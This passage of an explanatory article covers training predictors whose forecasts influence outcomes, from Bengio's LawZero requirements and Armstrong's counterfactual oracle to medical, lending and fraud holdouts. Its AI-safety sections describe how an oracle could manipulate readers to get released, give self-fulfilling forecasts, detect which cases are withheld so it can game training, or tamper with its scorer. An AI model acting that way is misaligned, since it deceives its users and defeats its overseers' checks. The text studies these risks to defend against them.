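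Slow outcomes can also bias the labels that the rule admits. Suppose a bank made 1,000 five-year loans one year before it deployed its predictor. By the deployment date, 30 borrowers have defaulted, 10 have repaid early and 960 loans are still running. The rule admits only the 40 settled loans, 75% of which ended in default. To avoid this bias, the developers should select loans by the date the bank made them and use only those at least five years old at deployment. Even the newest labels will then come from borrowers the bank approved five years before deployment.

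### Questions without a released answer

Developers can also get recent labels by admitting later outcomes, as long as the predictor never gave a forecast for the case. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a "natural" holdout made up of patients whose doctor chose not to use the ASPRE score for pre-eclampsia. They require that the patients be typical of the whole population and that the doctor treat them as other doctors would without a score. The second requirement could easily fail, since a doctor who declines to use a score may be unusually confident or experienced. Forecasts for other patients can also affect these cases.

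A looser rule also admits cases for which the predictor made a forecast, if the forecast stayed sealed until the outcome was settled. This adds labels, and the stored forecasts let developers check how accurate the deployed version was on cases it could not have affected. But developers have to trust that the forecasts stayed sealed, which requires the complete log described earlier, and they need to know why each one was sealed.

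LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. The system then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so it returns "noprediction" instead. The user doesn't see the 55%, but he sees the refusal and may take it as a sign that the procedure works. Bengio and colleagues add that a refusal can trigger a safe fallback policy, so the hidden forecast can affect events that way too. The label is therefore exposed to the predictor's influence even though the forecast was withheld. A seal works only if what people see and what other software does would have been the same whatever the forecast was.

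### Readers thought unable to act

The loosest rule admits outcomes even when people read the forecast, if the developers believe those readers could not have affected them. The researcher abroad in the dockworkers' example would have passed this test, but he put the forecast in a newsletter that the port's managers read.

Developers can be more confident that a prediction won't affect an outcome when nobody could change that outcome. LawZero's sample question is whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and anyone can read that forecast without affecting the weather. For a strike or a bank run, developers have to guess what the forecast's readers can do and whom they talk to. Developers who are short of labels also have a motive to guess that those readers won't affect the outcome.

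The error from wrongly assuming that readers didn't act is easy to estimate. If readers acted in 10% of the admitted cases, and their actions lowered the chance of the outcome in those cases by 20 percentage points, the average label is 2 points too low. Collecting more labels under the same rule won't reduce this error.

### LawZero's split between past and future

Bengio and colleagues use causation to separate the past from the future. For a given training run, the past consists of every record in the dataset, the choices about which records to collect, and anything that could have caused one of those records under any causal model the predictor considers. Everything else is the future. The forecasts the new predictor will release always belong to the future, and the framework allows only causal models in which those forecasts cannot affect the records.

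This is true for the predictor in training as long as the developers fix the dataset before they release any of its forecasts. The definition works like a date rule that resets with every training run. However, it does not protect against influence from older predictors. If version 3's forecasts changed some of the outcomes in version 4's dataset, those forecasts are causes of the records and so belong to version 4's past.

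The split determines what can go into the dataset, and Requirement 3.36 in the same paper limits how developers can use it. The training objective, the update rule and the rule for selecting checkpoints (saved versions of the model) must not contain any algorithmic signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the realised, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. Developers therefore may not simulate how readers would react and keep the version with the best simulated result.

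The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences. Training may penalise it for giving the wrong probability that a forecast will cause a bank run, but not for causing one. Bengio and colleagues suggest an objective with two parts that would meet the requirement:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

D is the fixed dataset. The first part trains Q_past, the predictor's beliefs about the records and what explains them. The second part trains Q_future, the predictor's forecasts of the future. The stop-gradient operator, sg, lets the second part use the beliefs in Q_past without changing them, so the predictor cannot adopt a false explanation of the past for the sake of convenient forecasts. Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed whether this construction also satisfies their paper's stricter, formal version of consequence invariance.

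### Influence through the choice of version

Requirement 3.36 has to cover checkpoints because the predictor's influence can return even when every gradient comes from unaffected labels. Suppose each firm in a group of small firms has a 50% chance of failing if lenders see no forecast. Developers train two versions of a predictor on unaffected labels. Version A predicts 50%, while version B errs slightly and predicts 55%. On unaffected labels, A has the better expected Brier score, at 0.2500 against 0.2525 (lower is better).

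The developers then try both versions with real lenders, who refuse credit to any firm with a forecast above 52%. Without credit, 90% of the firms fail. Version A still scores 0.2500, but B now scores 0.2125. If the developers keep the version with the better live score, they keep B, and 90 of every 100 firms fail instead of 50.

This can happen without either version having a goal. B's error was an accident, and the developers rewarded it when they compared the two finished models. If they compared twenty versions, they would be more likely to find one whose errors move outcomes in a helpful direction. If they then trained variations of the winner and compared those the same way, they would be slowly selecting for influence over outcomes. Using live error to decide when to stop training, or which settings to use, creates the same pressure.

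Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing among checkpoints by the error measured after deployment. They allow only measures that developers can calculate from the fixed dataset. In the example, developers would compare A and B on unaffected labels held out of training, and this comparison favours A.

Their wording covers only algorithmic signals, but a manager who picks version B after looking at a chart of live results has the same effect. Developers should therefore apply the requirement to people's decisions as well. A safety exception seems unavoidable, since any responsible developer would withdraw a version whose forecasts had caused a bank run. Such withdrawals also select versions by their consequences and favour those whose harm nobody notices, so developers should at least record each withdrawal and the reason for it.

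### Training the next predictor on the last one's effects

In Remark 3.31, Bengio and colleagues say that the effects of deployment must not feed back into the same training run. But if people later observe those effects, developers may add them as ordinary observations to a larger dataset for a subsequent run. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which calls for training without a feedback loop in which "deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors".

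The two passages conflict if taken literally. If a forecast causes a bank run and the next predictor trains on a record of it, a deployment outcome has helped shape the next predictor. The passages are compatible only if "selection" means ranking or rewarding predictors for their results, as in Requirement 3.36. Under that reading, the next predictor can learn from the bank run like any other event, but no predictor gets a better score for having caused it. Bengio and colleagues probably mean this, since they compare training to Bayesian updating, which favours hypotheses that explain the evidence well.

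The bias from exposed labels remains even on this narrower reading. The developers in the earlier ECMO example never reward a model for a death, so they could follow Requirement 3.36 throughout, and their second model would still predict that transplant patients have no chance of survival.

Bengio and colleagues have a possible answer to this, because their predictor is meant to treat released forecasts as causes. If the dataset showed that the hospital had received a forecast of 9% and had therefore not offered ECMO, the predictor could attribute the death partly to the missing treatment. For that, the developers would need to include the exposure log in the training data along with the outcomes, and they would need similar cases with different forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which a forecast can affect an outcome and adding the results to the dataset.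 This would provide some variation, but they report no experiments, and it's unclear how much a predictor could learn about intensive care from toy situations.

The larger dataset can also bring back the reward for influence once it includes outcomes that followed version 1's release. Suppose the developers compare version 1 with a new candidate on the whole dataset. Version 1 gets credit for every forecast that came true because version 1 made it. The comparison uses only fixed data, as Bengio and colleagues require, since those outcomes have already been recorded. But it also ranks checkpoints by error measured after deployment, which Bengio and colleagues forbid.

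Something similar happens if the developers start from version 1's weights instead of training from scratch. Where that version's forecasts were self-fulfilling, its error on the new labels is small, so further training barely changes those forecasts.

A stricter policy would keep the useful part of Remark 3.31. Developers could train on exposed labels if the exposure is recorded, but they would compare versions only on labels that none of the candidates or their predecessors could have affected.

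### What the admitted labels leave out

Even if every admitted label is unaffected, the labels as a group can be misleading. Suppose a forecasting site has 1,000 questions. It answers 600 of them publicly, mostly because users are worried about those events, and 40% of the 600 would happen if nobody read the forecasts. Only 10% of the other 400 events happen. A provenance rule admits the 400 and rejects the 600, so the admitted labels average 10%. The rate for all 1,000 questions without forecasts would be 28% (0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10%).

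Reweighting can sometimes correct this. Suppose the site can tell from its records which questions are about risky events and which are about calm ones. Risky events have a 44% chance of happening and calm ones 4%, whether or not the site publishes an answer.

| Type | Chance if unread | Answered publicly | Admitted for training | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 44% | 540 | 60 | 600 |
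| Calm | 4% | 60 | 340 | 400 |

The developers can give each admitted risky label a weight of 10, because 60 labels have to represent 600 questions. Each calm label gets a weight of about 1.18 (400/340). The weighted average is then 28%, as it should be. However, the 400 weighted labels estimate this average only about as precisely as 155 equally weighted ones would.

If the predictor's inputs include the type of question, a flexible enough model can learn the 44% and 4% rates from the admitted labels without weights. Its estimate for risky questions is still based on only 60 labels, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, compared with 2 points for 600 labels. Weights are more useful when the model is too simple to fit both types well, or when developers want to estimate its average error across all the questions.

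Reweighting fails if the site answers every risky question publicly, because no risky labels are left to weight. It also fails if users choose questions for reasons that the records don't capture. Suppose they ask about firms after hearing rumours of trouble. The 60 risky questions that nobody asked would then be about firms without rumours, and their outcomes would make the other 540 look safer than they are. Weights based on the recorded type can't correct this. Random assignment avoids both problems by giving every question a known chance of being withheld.

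### Scored patients whom doctors left untreated

Patients who received a score but no treatment cannot stand in for a random holdout, and using them can cause a large bias. In the first section's treatment example, patients with the same recorded data had an average risk of 50% without treatment. Suppose half of them have a worrying sign that doctors notice at the bedside but that isn't in the records. Their untreated risk is 70%, and the other half's is 30%. If doctors who see the score treat everyone with the sign and nobody else, the untreated patients have an outcome rate of 30%. A model trained on them would underestimate the average untreated risk by 20 percentage points.

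Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give a second reason not to use these patients. Some of the people f describes get aspirin even without a score, and a group of only untreated patients leaves them out.

They also consider a more sophisticated method, which uses records of who got aspirin:

f(x) = P(outcome | x, aspirin) × P(aspirin | x, no score) + P(outcome | x, no aspirin) × P(no aspirin | x, no score).

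Researchers could ask doctors how often they would prescribe aspirin without a score. The risks with and without aspirin would come from ordinary records, so no patient would have to go without a score. For example, if the risk is 8% with aspirin and 20% without it, and doctors without a score would give aspirin to 30% of women with these measurements, f is 16.4%.

The method fails if the score alone determines who gets treated. If every woman with these measurements now gets aspirin because her score is high, the records contain no similar women who went without it, so the 20% is missing and the developers cannot calculate f.

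Unrecorded signs can make the formula's result wrong even when the records include both treated and untreated women. A score may lead doctors to rely more on the recorded measurements and less on what they notice at the bedside. This changes which women go untreated, so the outcome rate in the untreated group is no longer the correct one to use in the formula.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that some randomness in who gets aspirin would ease the first problem, but only if there were a substantial amount of it for every combination of measurements. To create this randomness, a hospital would have to assign the aspirin itself by chance, which is harder to justify than withholding a score and letting doctors use their own judgement.

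## Withholding predictions at random

Researchers in two fields separately proposed random holdouts. In AI safety, Stuart Armstrong proposed them to remove a powerful system's incentive to manipulate the people who read its answers. Medical statisticians wanted to correct the bias that treatment introduces into a risk score's training data.

### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, is arbitrarily intelligent and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it. If the oracle earned its reward after people had read its answer, it could gain more from giving the answer that gets it released than from giving a true one.

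Their remedy is to reward the oracle only when nobody reads it. With some small probability an "erasure" occurs, and the answer goes to an automated system instead of to people. The system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was. If no erasure occurs, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people see the answer. The reward is

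R = I_E × S(F, o).

F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule for which higher scores are better. I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise.

The oracle gains nothing from manipulation under this formula. Its reward is zero whenever people read its answer, so its expected reward is the probability of an erasure times the expected score when one occurs. Nobody reads the answer o during an erasure, so o cannot change F. In symbols, E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o, where E inside the brackets is the erasure. Because the oracle cannot influence the outcome it is scored on, a proper scoring rule gives its honest estimate the highest expected reward.

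Suppose the chance of a bank run is 20% if nobody sees a forecast, but a published forecast of 90% would cause one. Let the score be 1 minus the Brier score, and suppose the oracle is rewarded with this score only during an erasure, when its forecast is withheld. During an erasure, a forecast of 20% earns 0.84 on average and a forecast of 90% earns 0.35. If erasures happen in 1% of cases, the expected rewards are 0.0084 and 0.0035. The oracle gains nothing from being able to cause a run, because its forecast can do so only when it is published, and the reward is then zero.

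*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the design as a coin flip between a "read mode" and a "reward mode". The system has an incentive to influence the world only in reward mode, and the means to do so only in read mode. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the same design as two copies of the world, with the reward depending only on the copy where nobody reads the answer.

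Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The network trained only on cases where its prediction was withheld. Its error fell to zero on those cases, but not on the published predictions. For a company that would make 6 if nobody saw a forecast, the correct answer under this training is 6, and publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. Naive retraining on published cases would have settled at 10.5, where the prediction equals the profit.

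*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects to the counterfactual question itself. People who ask an oracle something intend to read the answer, so a question that assumes they never will has a false premise. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer doesn't describe what will happen once they read it. This is a good objection for an investor who wants to know the company's actual profit, but a much weaker one for the doctor deciding whether to prescribe aspirin.

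### Two variants of the oracle

Paul Christiano asked whether the design needed a reward function. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that it does not. In this version the oracle is a sequence predictor, which receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. When the operators erase a prediction, they add a message, e, to the history. The predictor must predict the next observation as well as it can, assuming that an erasure is happening. If no information leaks out, the erased prediction does not affect the probability of any possible observation after the erasure.

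Armstrong adds that comparing the predictions with and without e shows how far the published prediction could manipulate the outcome. A small gap doesn't prove that publishing is harmless, however. In the earlier petrol example, the forecast with e would be 30%, and the forecast without it could be either fixed point, 20% or 80%, so the gap would be 10 or 50 points depending on which one the predictor found.

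*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasures into the system's own planning. The oracle works out its answer in a model of the world where nobody reads that answer, while real people may read every one. Nobody has to go without a prediction, but this also means that no labels are collected from cases where the prediction was withheld. The forecast's accuracy depends on how well the model represents what happens when the answer stays hidden, and if people read every answer, new outcomes can't test this directly.

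### The medical version

Liley and colleagues proposed a new holdout in each period between updates, made up of patients whose scores the hospital never calculates. If the hospital chooses them at random, the holdout also works like a clinical trial of the score. In the first section's treatment example, 50% of the withheld patients would have the outcome, compared with 30% of those whose doctors saw the original score. The hospital would learn that showing the score prevents 20 cases per 100 patients. (Those in the holdout lose that benefit, which is the main ethical difficulty.)

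Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues added a schedule that takes the holdout from the end of each period, as close as possible to the next update, so that the labels are still recent when the new score comes into use. For pre-eclampsia, the developers would also have to wait some months for the pregnancies to end.

The oracle and the medical holdout are nearly the same procedure. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains that erasing a prediction makes the current case a training case. The predictor keeps learning from such cases while it is in use, so it can adjust when the world changes.

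### The procedure in order

1. **Choose the unit.** A unit should include every prediction that could reveal or replace another. For the pre-eclampsia score, this is a pregnancy instead of a single visit. For a forecasting site, the chance of a port strike before July and the chance of one before August belong together, because a published answer to one tells readers a lot about the other. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share one erasure, with the oracle's reward being the sum of the scores.
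2. **Draw the assignment.** A random number decides whether to withhold the unit, and the developers record the withholding rate. The predictor must not be able to see or affect the draw. One draw should last for the life of the unit, or users could keep asking until they got an answer.
3. **Seal or omit the prediction.** Developers can store the prediction where no person or other software can open it, or they can leave it uncalculated. If they keep the inputs and the model version, they can still calculate an omitted score after the outcome and check its accuracy.
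4. **Wait for the outcome.** Dai notes that people may look at the question, as long as they don't see the answer. Some questions need more than patience. As Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone actually tests the treatment when the answer is hidden.
5. **Score the prediction.** An automatic process compares it with an outcome from a source that the developers named in advance.
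6. **Update only on withheld cases.** If the withholding rate varies, each case counts in inverse proportion to its rate.

With the Brier score, the last step minimises

Σ (I_i / p_i) × (q_i − y_i)².

Here q_i is the prediction for case i, y_i is the outcome, and p_i is the probability that the prediction is withheld. I_i is 1 if the prediction is withheld and 0 otherwise. A case with a 5% chance of being withheld gets a weight of 20 if it is withheld and 0 if it isn't, so every case has an average weight of 1.

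The scoring step relies on a machine that the predictor cannot manipulate, a condition that Armstrong and O'Rourke state. In a comment on Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical system in the same world as the oracle, so a sufficiently clever oracle might tamper with it. Dai replied that the risk seems much smaller if the output sits in a memory buffer until a simple calculation compares it with the label. He later withdrew his claim that this makes cheating impossible. For a medical risk score, such tampering is unlikely, and ordinary access controls should be enough.

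### Drawing before or after the prediction

Liley and colleagues have to choose the holdout before scoring, because they never calculate scores for the cases in it. Dai quotes Christiano's argument for choosing which answers to withhold after the system has produced them. If the system cannot predict the random choice, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the cases people read, so good behaviour on the training cases should carry over to the cases people read.

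Withholding predictions can fail as a safeguard if the predictor can tell which cases are withheld. Training corrects its errors only on those cases, so it could forecast bank runs accurately in the holdout and give 90% for every published question without raising its training error. It could identify withheld cases even without an input labelled "withheld". For example, if a hospital withholds scores only on Tuesdays, the date is enough.

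Keeping the draw secret from the predictor matters more than whether it happens before or after the prediction. A hospital that draws first gets the same protection if it keeps the list away from the predictor and out of its inputs. Draws that an auditor can repeat, like those of the Decision Service, need a secret key because a predictor with access to the method and the case identifier could otherwise compute the result.

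Armstrong's message e makes the predictor assume an erasure. This is safe, despite the apparent conflict with this rule, because the predictor makes the same assumption for the answers people read. If developers made it assume an erasure only for the hidden answers, all the others could be self-fulfilling forecasts.

Drawing after the prediction is made also allows the withholding rate to depend on the prediction, which can save money but can reward false forecasts. Suppose developers withhold 10% of forecasts up to 50% and only 5% of higher ones. For an event with a 60% chance, the honest forecast scores 0.76 on average when withheld, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.75. Multiplying by the withholding rates gives expected rewards of 0.038 and 0.075, so the false forecast earns almost twice as much. Dividing each reward by the recorded rate restores the expected rewards to 0.76 and 0.75, so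 the honest forecast earns more again.

### Zero reward or no update

Armstrong and O'Rourke give the oracle a reward of zero whenever people read its answer. The zero is the same for every answer, so it does no harm if the oracle already has a correct model of the rules. But a predictor that has to learn from experience can learn the wrong thing from these zeros.

Suppose the predictor in the bank-run example keeps an average reward for each forecast it has tried, and 1% of cases are withheld. It has forecast 20% in 50 cases, none of which were in the holdout, so the average reward for that forecast is 0. A run of 50 cases with none withheld happens about 60% of the time. The predictor has also forecast 90% in 50 cases. One of those was in the holdout, no bank run followed, and the forecast received a reward of 0.19. The average for 90% is therefore 0.0038, so the predictor now prefers the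 forecast that would ruin the bank. The averages would become accurate with enough cases, but people read 99% of the forecasts in the meantime.

Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which forecast is best, but it can change which result of the draw earns more. If the reward is minus the Brier score, a perfect forecast earns 0 and every other forecast earns less. A forecast that people read also earns 0, so a predictor that could influence the draw would do best by getting its forecasts read. If the reward is 1 minus the Brier score, it would do best by getting them withheld.

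Skipping the update avoids these problems. If people read a prediction, developers leave that case out of training, with no reward and no label. In the example, the predictor would have no record for the 20% forecast yet, which is better than a misleading record of zero. Skipping the update is also the simplest option in supervised learning.

Early predictions remain a problem under either rule. A new predictor that withholds 1% of its predictions still publishes nearly all of its first ones. Developers can reduce this risk by training on old records first, or by withholding all predictions until they are good enough to release.

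### What to tell the staff

A doctor who sees a blank where the score usually appears may take it as a sign of low risk, or may watch the patient more closely. Either reaction changes the outcome. If extra attention prevented a tenth of the cases, a risk of 50% would appear in the labels as 45%. The screen should therefore include a note that the score was hidden at random and that the blank carries no information about the patient.

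Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues are not very worried that doctors may use what they learn from scores when treating holdout patients. If the change in practice lasts, they count it as part of the normal drift in risks, which updating is meant to follow. If it doesn't last, they suggest having some staff treat only holdout patients and others treat only patients with scores, for example by randomising in groups. The hospital then has to make sure the groups are comparable.

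They mention that in some settings, if it is ethically appropriate, holdout patients could receive dummy scores based on no data, such as an expert's general opinion. Staff would not know which patients were in the holdout, but the labels would then describe what happens when doctors see the dummy score. In the treatment example, a dummy score of 20% would lead doctors to treat a fifth of the patients, and the outcome rate would be 42% instead of the 50% that the developers want to estimate. A doctor who trusts the dummy score may also withhold a treatment that the patient needs.

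### Breaking the seal in an emergency

Withholding a score doesn't stop a doctor from treating the patient. If a woman in the holdout has alarming symptoms, her doctor can act on them without compromising her label, because f includes ordinary care. Hospitals can therefore be strict about who opens a sealed score. A sensible rule would let only a senior clinician outside the treating team open one, and would require a recorded reason.

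Opening a sealed score still distorts the data. Suppose a hospital withholds the scores of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would have the outcome if no doctor saw their scores. The developers need to measure this 20% rate. Doctors open the scores of the 50 patients who look most ill. Without the scores, 40 of the 50 would have had the outcome, but extra treatment prevents it in 20 of them. The measured rate is then 16.8% if the developers drop all 50 patients and 18% if they keep them.

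*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in lending. Staff may reject an applicant because of a court judgment even though the scoring model would accept him, so whether the lender sees a repayment record depends on facts outside the model's inputs. Labels lost this way are "missing not at random", so reweighting can't fully correct for their absence.

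Developers can at least limit the error. Anywhere from none to all of the 50 patients with opened scores would have had the outcome, so the true rate among the 1,000 is between 16% and 21%. The width of this range equals the share of seals that doctors opened, so with five opened seals it would be only half a percentage point.

An automatic rule that released every withheld score above 90% would leave no patients with such scores in the holdout, so the developers could never check or update the model for them. Withholding those scores at a lower, known rate would preserve some labels for these patients. If that is unacceptable, the hospital should exclude them from the draw and state that the holdout doesn't cover them.

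### Loans and payments let through at random

Some companies already give up a little money to get better labels. They usually randomise the action, for instance by approving some loans that the model would reject. The label then shows what happens if the company lends, which is what a lender needs to predict. A medical holdout randomly withholds the prediction instead and leaves the action to the doctor.

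Kozodoi and colleagues had data from Monedo, a company that made small loans to customers in Spain. Of 59,593 applications, Monedo approved 1,967 at random, or about 3.3%. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), which calls the lender Kreditech, explains that these customers got their loans without any scoring. In the random sample, 66% of customers fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo accepted in the normal way.

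The two rates cannot come from the same mix of applicants. Even if all 18,047 rejected applicants in the data had been bad risks, the overall rate would be only 58%. Monedo accepted 69% of the applicants in the data, but Kozodoi and colleagues put its historical acceptance rate at 20–40%, so the data probably contain too few rejections. If Monedo accepted 30% of applicants, an overall rate of 66% would mean that 78% of rejected applicants were bad risks, which is plausible.

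The random sample was most useful for checking models. Kozodoi and colleagues measured how well each model ranked bad loans above good ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Estimates based only on accepted loans were off by about 0.12. A method that also used the rejected applications, with prior estimates of their risk, was off by 0.01. Correcting the training data helped less. When the lender accepted only the applicants who looked safest, the best correction reduced the share of bad loans from 23.9% to 22.1%. Measuring either improvement reliably required the random sample.

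Insurers have the opposite gap in their labels, because they learn whether a claim is fraudulent only by investigating it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that investigating only suspicious claims can teach a model the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends selecting claims to investigate at random, with each claim's probability of selection proportional to its predicted chance of fraud.

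*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about the payments company Stripe, describes the most detailed commercial scheme. Stripe's model gives each payment a fraud score. In his example, the company blocks payments that score above 50, so nobody finds out whether those payments were fraudulent. When the developers retrained the model a year later on the payments that had gone through, it performed much worse. Manapat says that fraudsters had changed their behaviour, but not enough to explain such a large drop.

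Stripe's first solution was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat illustrates this with invented figures. Out of 100,000 high-scoring payments, 5,000 go through, and 4,000 of those turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 high-scoring payments, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments have low scores, so the model catches 89% of all fraud. The developers also give each high-scoring payment that went through a weight of 20 in training, and can test any number of new models on the same records.

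Letting through 5% of the most obvious frauds is expensive, and the company learns little from it. Stripe therefore changed to letting payments through at a rate that falls as the score rises. In Manapat's illustration, the rate is 30% for a score of 55, 20% for a score of 65, and perhaps one in 10,000 for a score of 100. He also advises letting through or blocking a whole session rather than randomising single payments, because a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row.

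Random withholding works only if nobody else acts on the score. Stripe's product also lets businesses send payments of intermediate risk to a human reviewer. If a reviewer cancelled a payment that Stripe let through at random, Stripe would lose the label.

The falling rate made Stripe's estimates of the model's accuracy, tracked over a moving 90-day window, jump up and down. Manapat traced the jumps to single payments with very high scores. A payment with a one in 10,000 chance of going through has a weight of 10,000, so the whole estimate moved when one such payment entered the window and again when it left.

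## How many predictions to withhold

A larger random holdout makes the updated score more accurate, but it leaves more people without the current score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculate the best size from how many people the score covers, how much worse people fare without it, and how quickly the score improves with more training cases.

### The cost function

Suppose N cases arrive between one update and the next, and the developers withhold the predictions for n of them. Let k1 be the average cost of a withheld case and k2(n) the average cost of a case whose score comes from a model trained on n withheld cases. "Cost" can mean the number of bad outcomes, or it can include the price and side effects of treatment. The total is

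total cost = k1·n + k2(n)·(N − n).

The new score is used in the next period, so multiplying k2(n) by N − n assumes that the next holdout will be about the same size.

As n grows, k2 falls along a learning curve, and each additional training case helps less than the one before. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which gives

k1 − k2(n) = −k2′(n)·(N − n),

where k2′(n) is the slope of the learning curve. The left side is what one more withheld person loses by going without a score. The right side is what everyone else gains from one more training case. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that there is a single best size if returns diminish in this way, if a score trained on enough cases is better than no score, and if a score trained on very few is worse.

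For example, let N = 100,000, k1 = 1 and k2(n) = 0.2 + 10/√n. The condition becomes

0.8 − 10/√n = 5 × (100,000 − n)/n^1.5,

and the solution is n ≈ 7,680, or about 7,700 withheld cases. The updated score then costs 0.314 per case, and the total is about 36,700, compared with 100,000 if nobody had a score. One more withheld person would lose 0.686, and the other 92,320 people would together gain the same amount, at about 0.0000074 each.

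The total changes little near the best holdout size. Withholding 10,000 cases gives a total of 37,000, less than 1% above the minimum, but withholding only 1,000 gives about 52,100. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise choosing a larger holdout when in doubt, because each unnecessary withheld case adds at most a fixed amount to the total, while the total can rise much faster as the holdout shrinks below the best size.

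### What changes the answer

The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Best holdout | Share of cases | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,680 | 7.7% | 0.367 |
| N = 10,000 | 1,750 | 17.5% | 0.537 |
| N = 1,000,000 | 34,700 | 3.5% | 0.280 |
| k2(n) = 0.2 + 5/√n | 4,750 | 4.7% | 0.307 |
| k2(n) = 0.2 + 20/√n | 12,560 | 12.6% | 0.457 |
| k2(n) = 0.2 + 1,000/n | 11,180 | 11.2% | 0.369 |
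| k1 = 2 | 4,380 | 4.4% | 0.423 |

The best holdout size grows more slowly than the population, so a widely used score can have a smaller share of its predictions withheld. If ten similar hospitals with 100,000 patients each ran separate holdouts, they would withhold about 76,800 predictions in total. If they shared one score, they could withhold 34,700, and the score would be more accurate.

For a learning curve of the form k2(n) = c + a/n^b, and a holdout that is small compared with N, the best size is roughly

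n ≈ (a·b·N/(k1 − c))^(1/(1 + b)).

In the worked example, b is 1/2, so the holdout grows roughly as N^(2/3). If the error falls as 1/n, which is typical of simple models such as linear regression, b is 1 and the holdout grows as √N.

The best holdout size depends on the steepness of the learning curve as well as its height. The curves 0.2 + 10/√n and 0.2 + 1,000/n both give 0.3 at 10,000 cases, but the second is twice as steep there, so an extra case helps more and the best holdout is larger. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues similarly found in simulations that a more accurate score does not always need a smaller holdout.

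The formula compares holdouts of different sizes but leaves out the option of keeping the old score, so developers have to check that separately. In the worked example, the best holdout gives an average cost of 0.367 per case. If the old score's average cost is still lower despite drift, the developers should keep it for another period and withhold no predictions.

### Four strategies over many updates

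Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare four strategies for a score that stays in use for a long time:

- a new random holdout before each update;
- no update, so the original score stays in use;
- naive retraining on people whose doctors saw the score;
- any other strategy that leaves a lasting error in the estimate of f, the risk when nobody sees a score.

Each strategy is judged by how many more bad outcomes occur under it than would occur if doctors had a perfect estimate of f.

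The proofs assume that f drifts by a meaningful amount, and that it does so gradually and unpredictably. They also assume that people arrive at a steady rate, that the squared error from limited training data falls as 1/n, and that the score is useful. Useful means that a perfect score would prevent some bad outcomes, and that the excess cost of an imperfect score is proportional to its mean squared error. (Most of the results survive a looser link between cost and error.)

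**Holdout.** Suppose N people arrive each year. The developers update the score N^b times a year and withhold N^a predictions before each update. Three costs then limit performance:

- The withheld people cost an amount proportional to N^a × N^b, the size of each holdout times the number of updates.
- Errors from limited training data cost N × 1/N^a, because everyone with a score bears them.
- Drift between updates costs at most an amount proportional to N × 1/N^b, because more frequent updates leave less time for the score to go out of date.

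Increasing a or b reduces one of the last two costs but raises the first. All three grow at the same rate when a and b are both one third, so the total excess cost grows no faster than N^(2/3). With a thousand times as many people, the developers would make ten times as many updates and withhold ten times as many predictions for each. The total excess cost would be about a hundred times as large, which is about a tenth as much per person.

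**No update.** As mentioned earlier, the excess cost grows at least in proportion to N.

**Naive retraining** also has an excess cost that grows at least in proportion to N. The more bad outcomes doctors prevent with this year's score, the further next year's score is from f. Suppose a perfect score would prevent 10 cases per 100 patients, and a mean squared error of 0.01 leads to one extra case per 100. After a year with a perfect score, the retrained score differs from f by 10 percentage points on average, so its mean squared error is at least 0.01 and it leads to at least one extra case per 100 patients the next year. A worse score this year would make next year's better, but doctors would prevent fewer cases this year.

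**Other biased strategies.** The same lower limit applies to any strategy whose error doesn't vanish as the data grow. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe one such strategy, which some of them used to update a Scottish score for predicting emergency hospital admissions. Nobody had planned a holdout, so they gave each patient the higher of the old score and a naively retrained one. This avoids the dangerous underestimates, and they considered it satisfactory for a single update but untenable in the long term. No update can lower a patient's score, so if the patient's risk falls from 40% to 20%, the score stays at 40%.

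In a simulation with drifting risk and an update every ten time units, results worsened steadily when the model was never updated and dramatically when it was naively retrained. With a holdout, results stayed good except for a sharp, brief decline each time the developers withheld scores.

The N^(2/3) rate requires more frequent updates as the population grows, which may be impractical. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that the European Union treats each update of a medical risk model as a new score that needs approval. If the interval between updates is fixed, drift makes the excess cost of a holdout proportional to N too. Even then, for a short enough interval and a large enough population, a holdout costs almost the same as an imaginary "oracle" strategy in which developers could see unaffected outcomes without withholding any predictions. The other strategies still cost more than the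 oracle.

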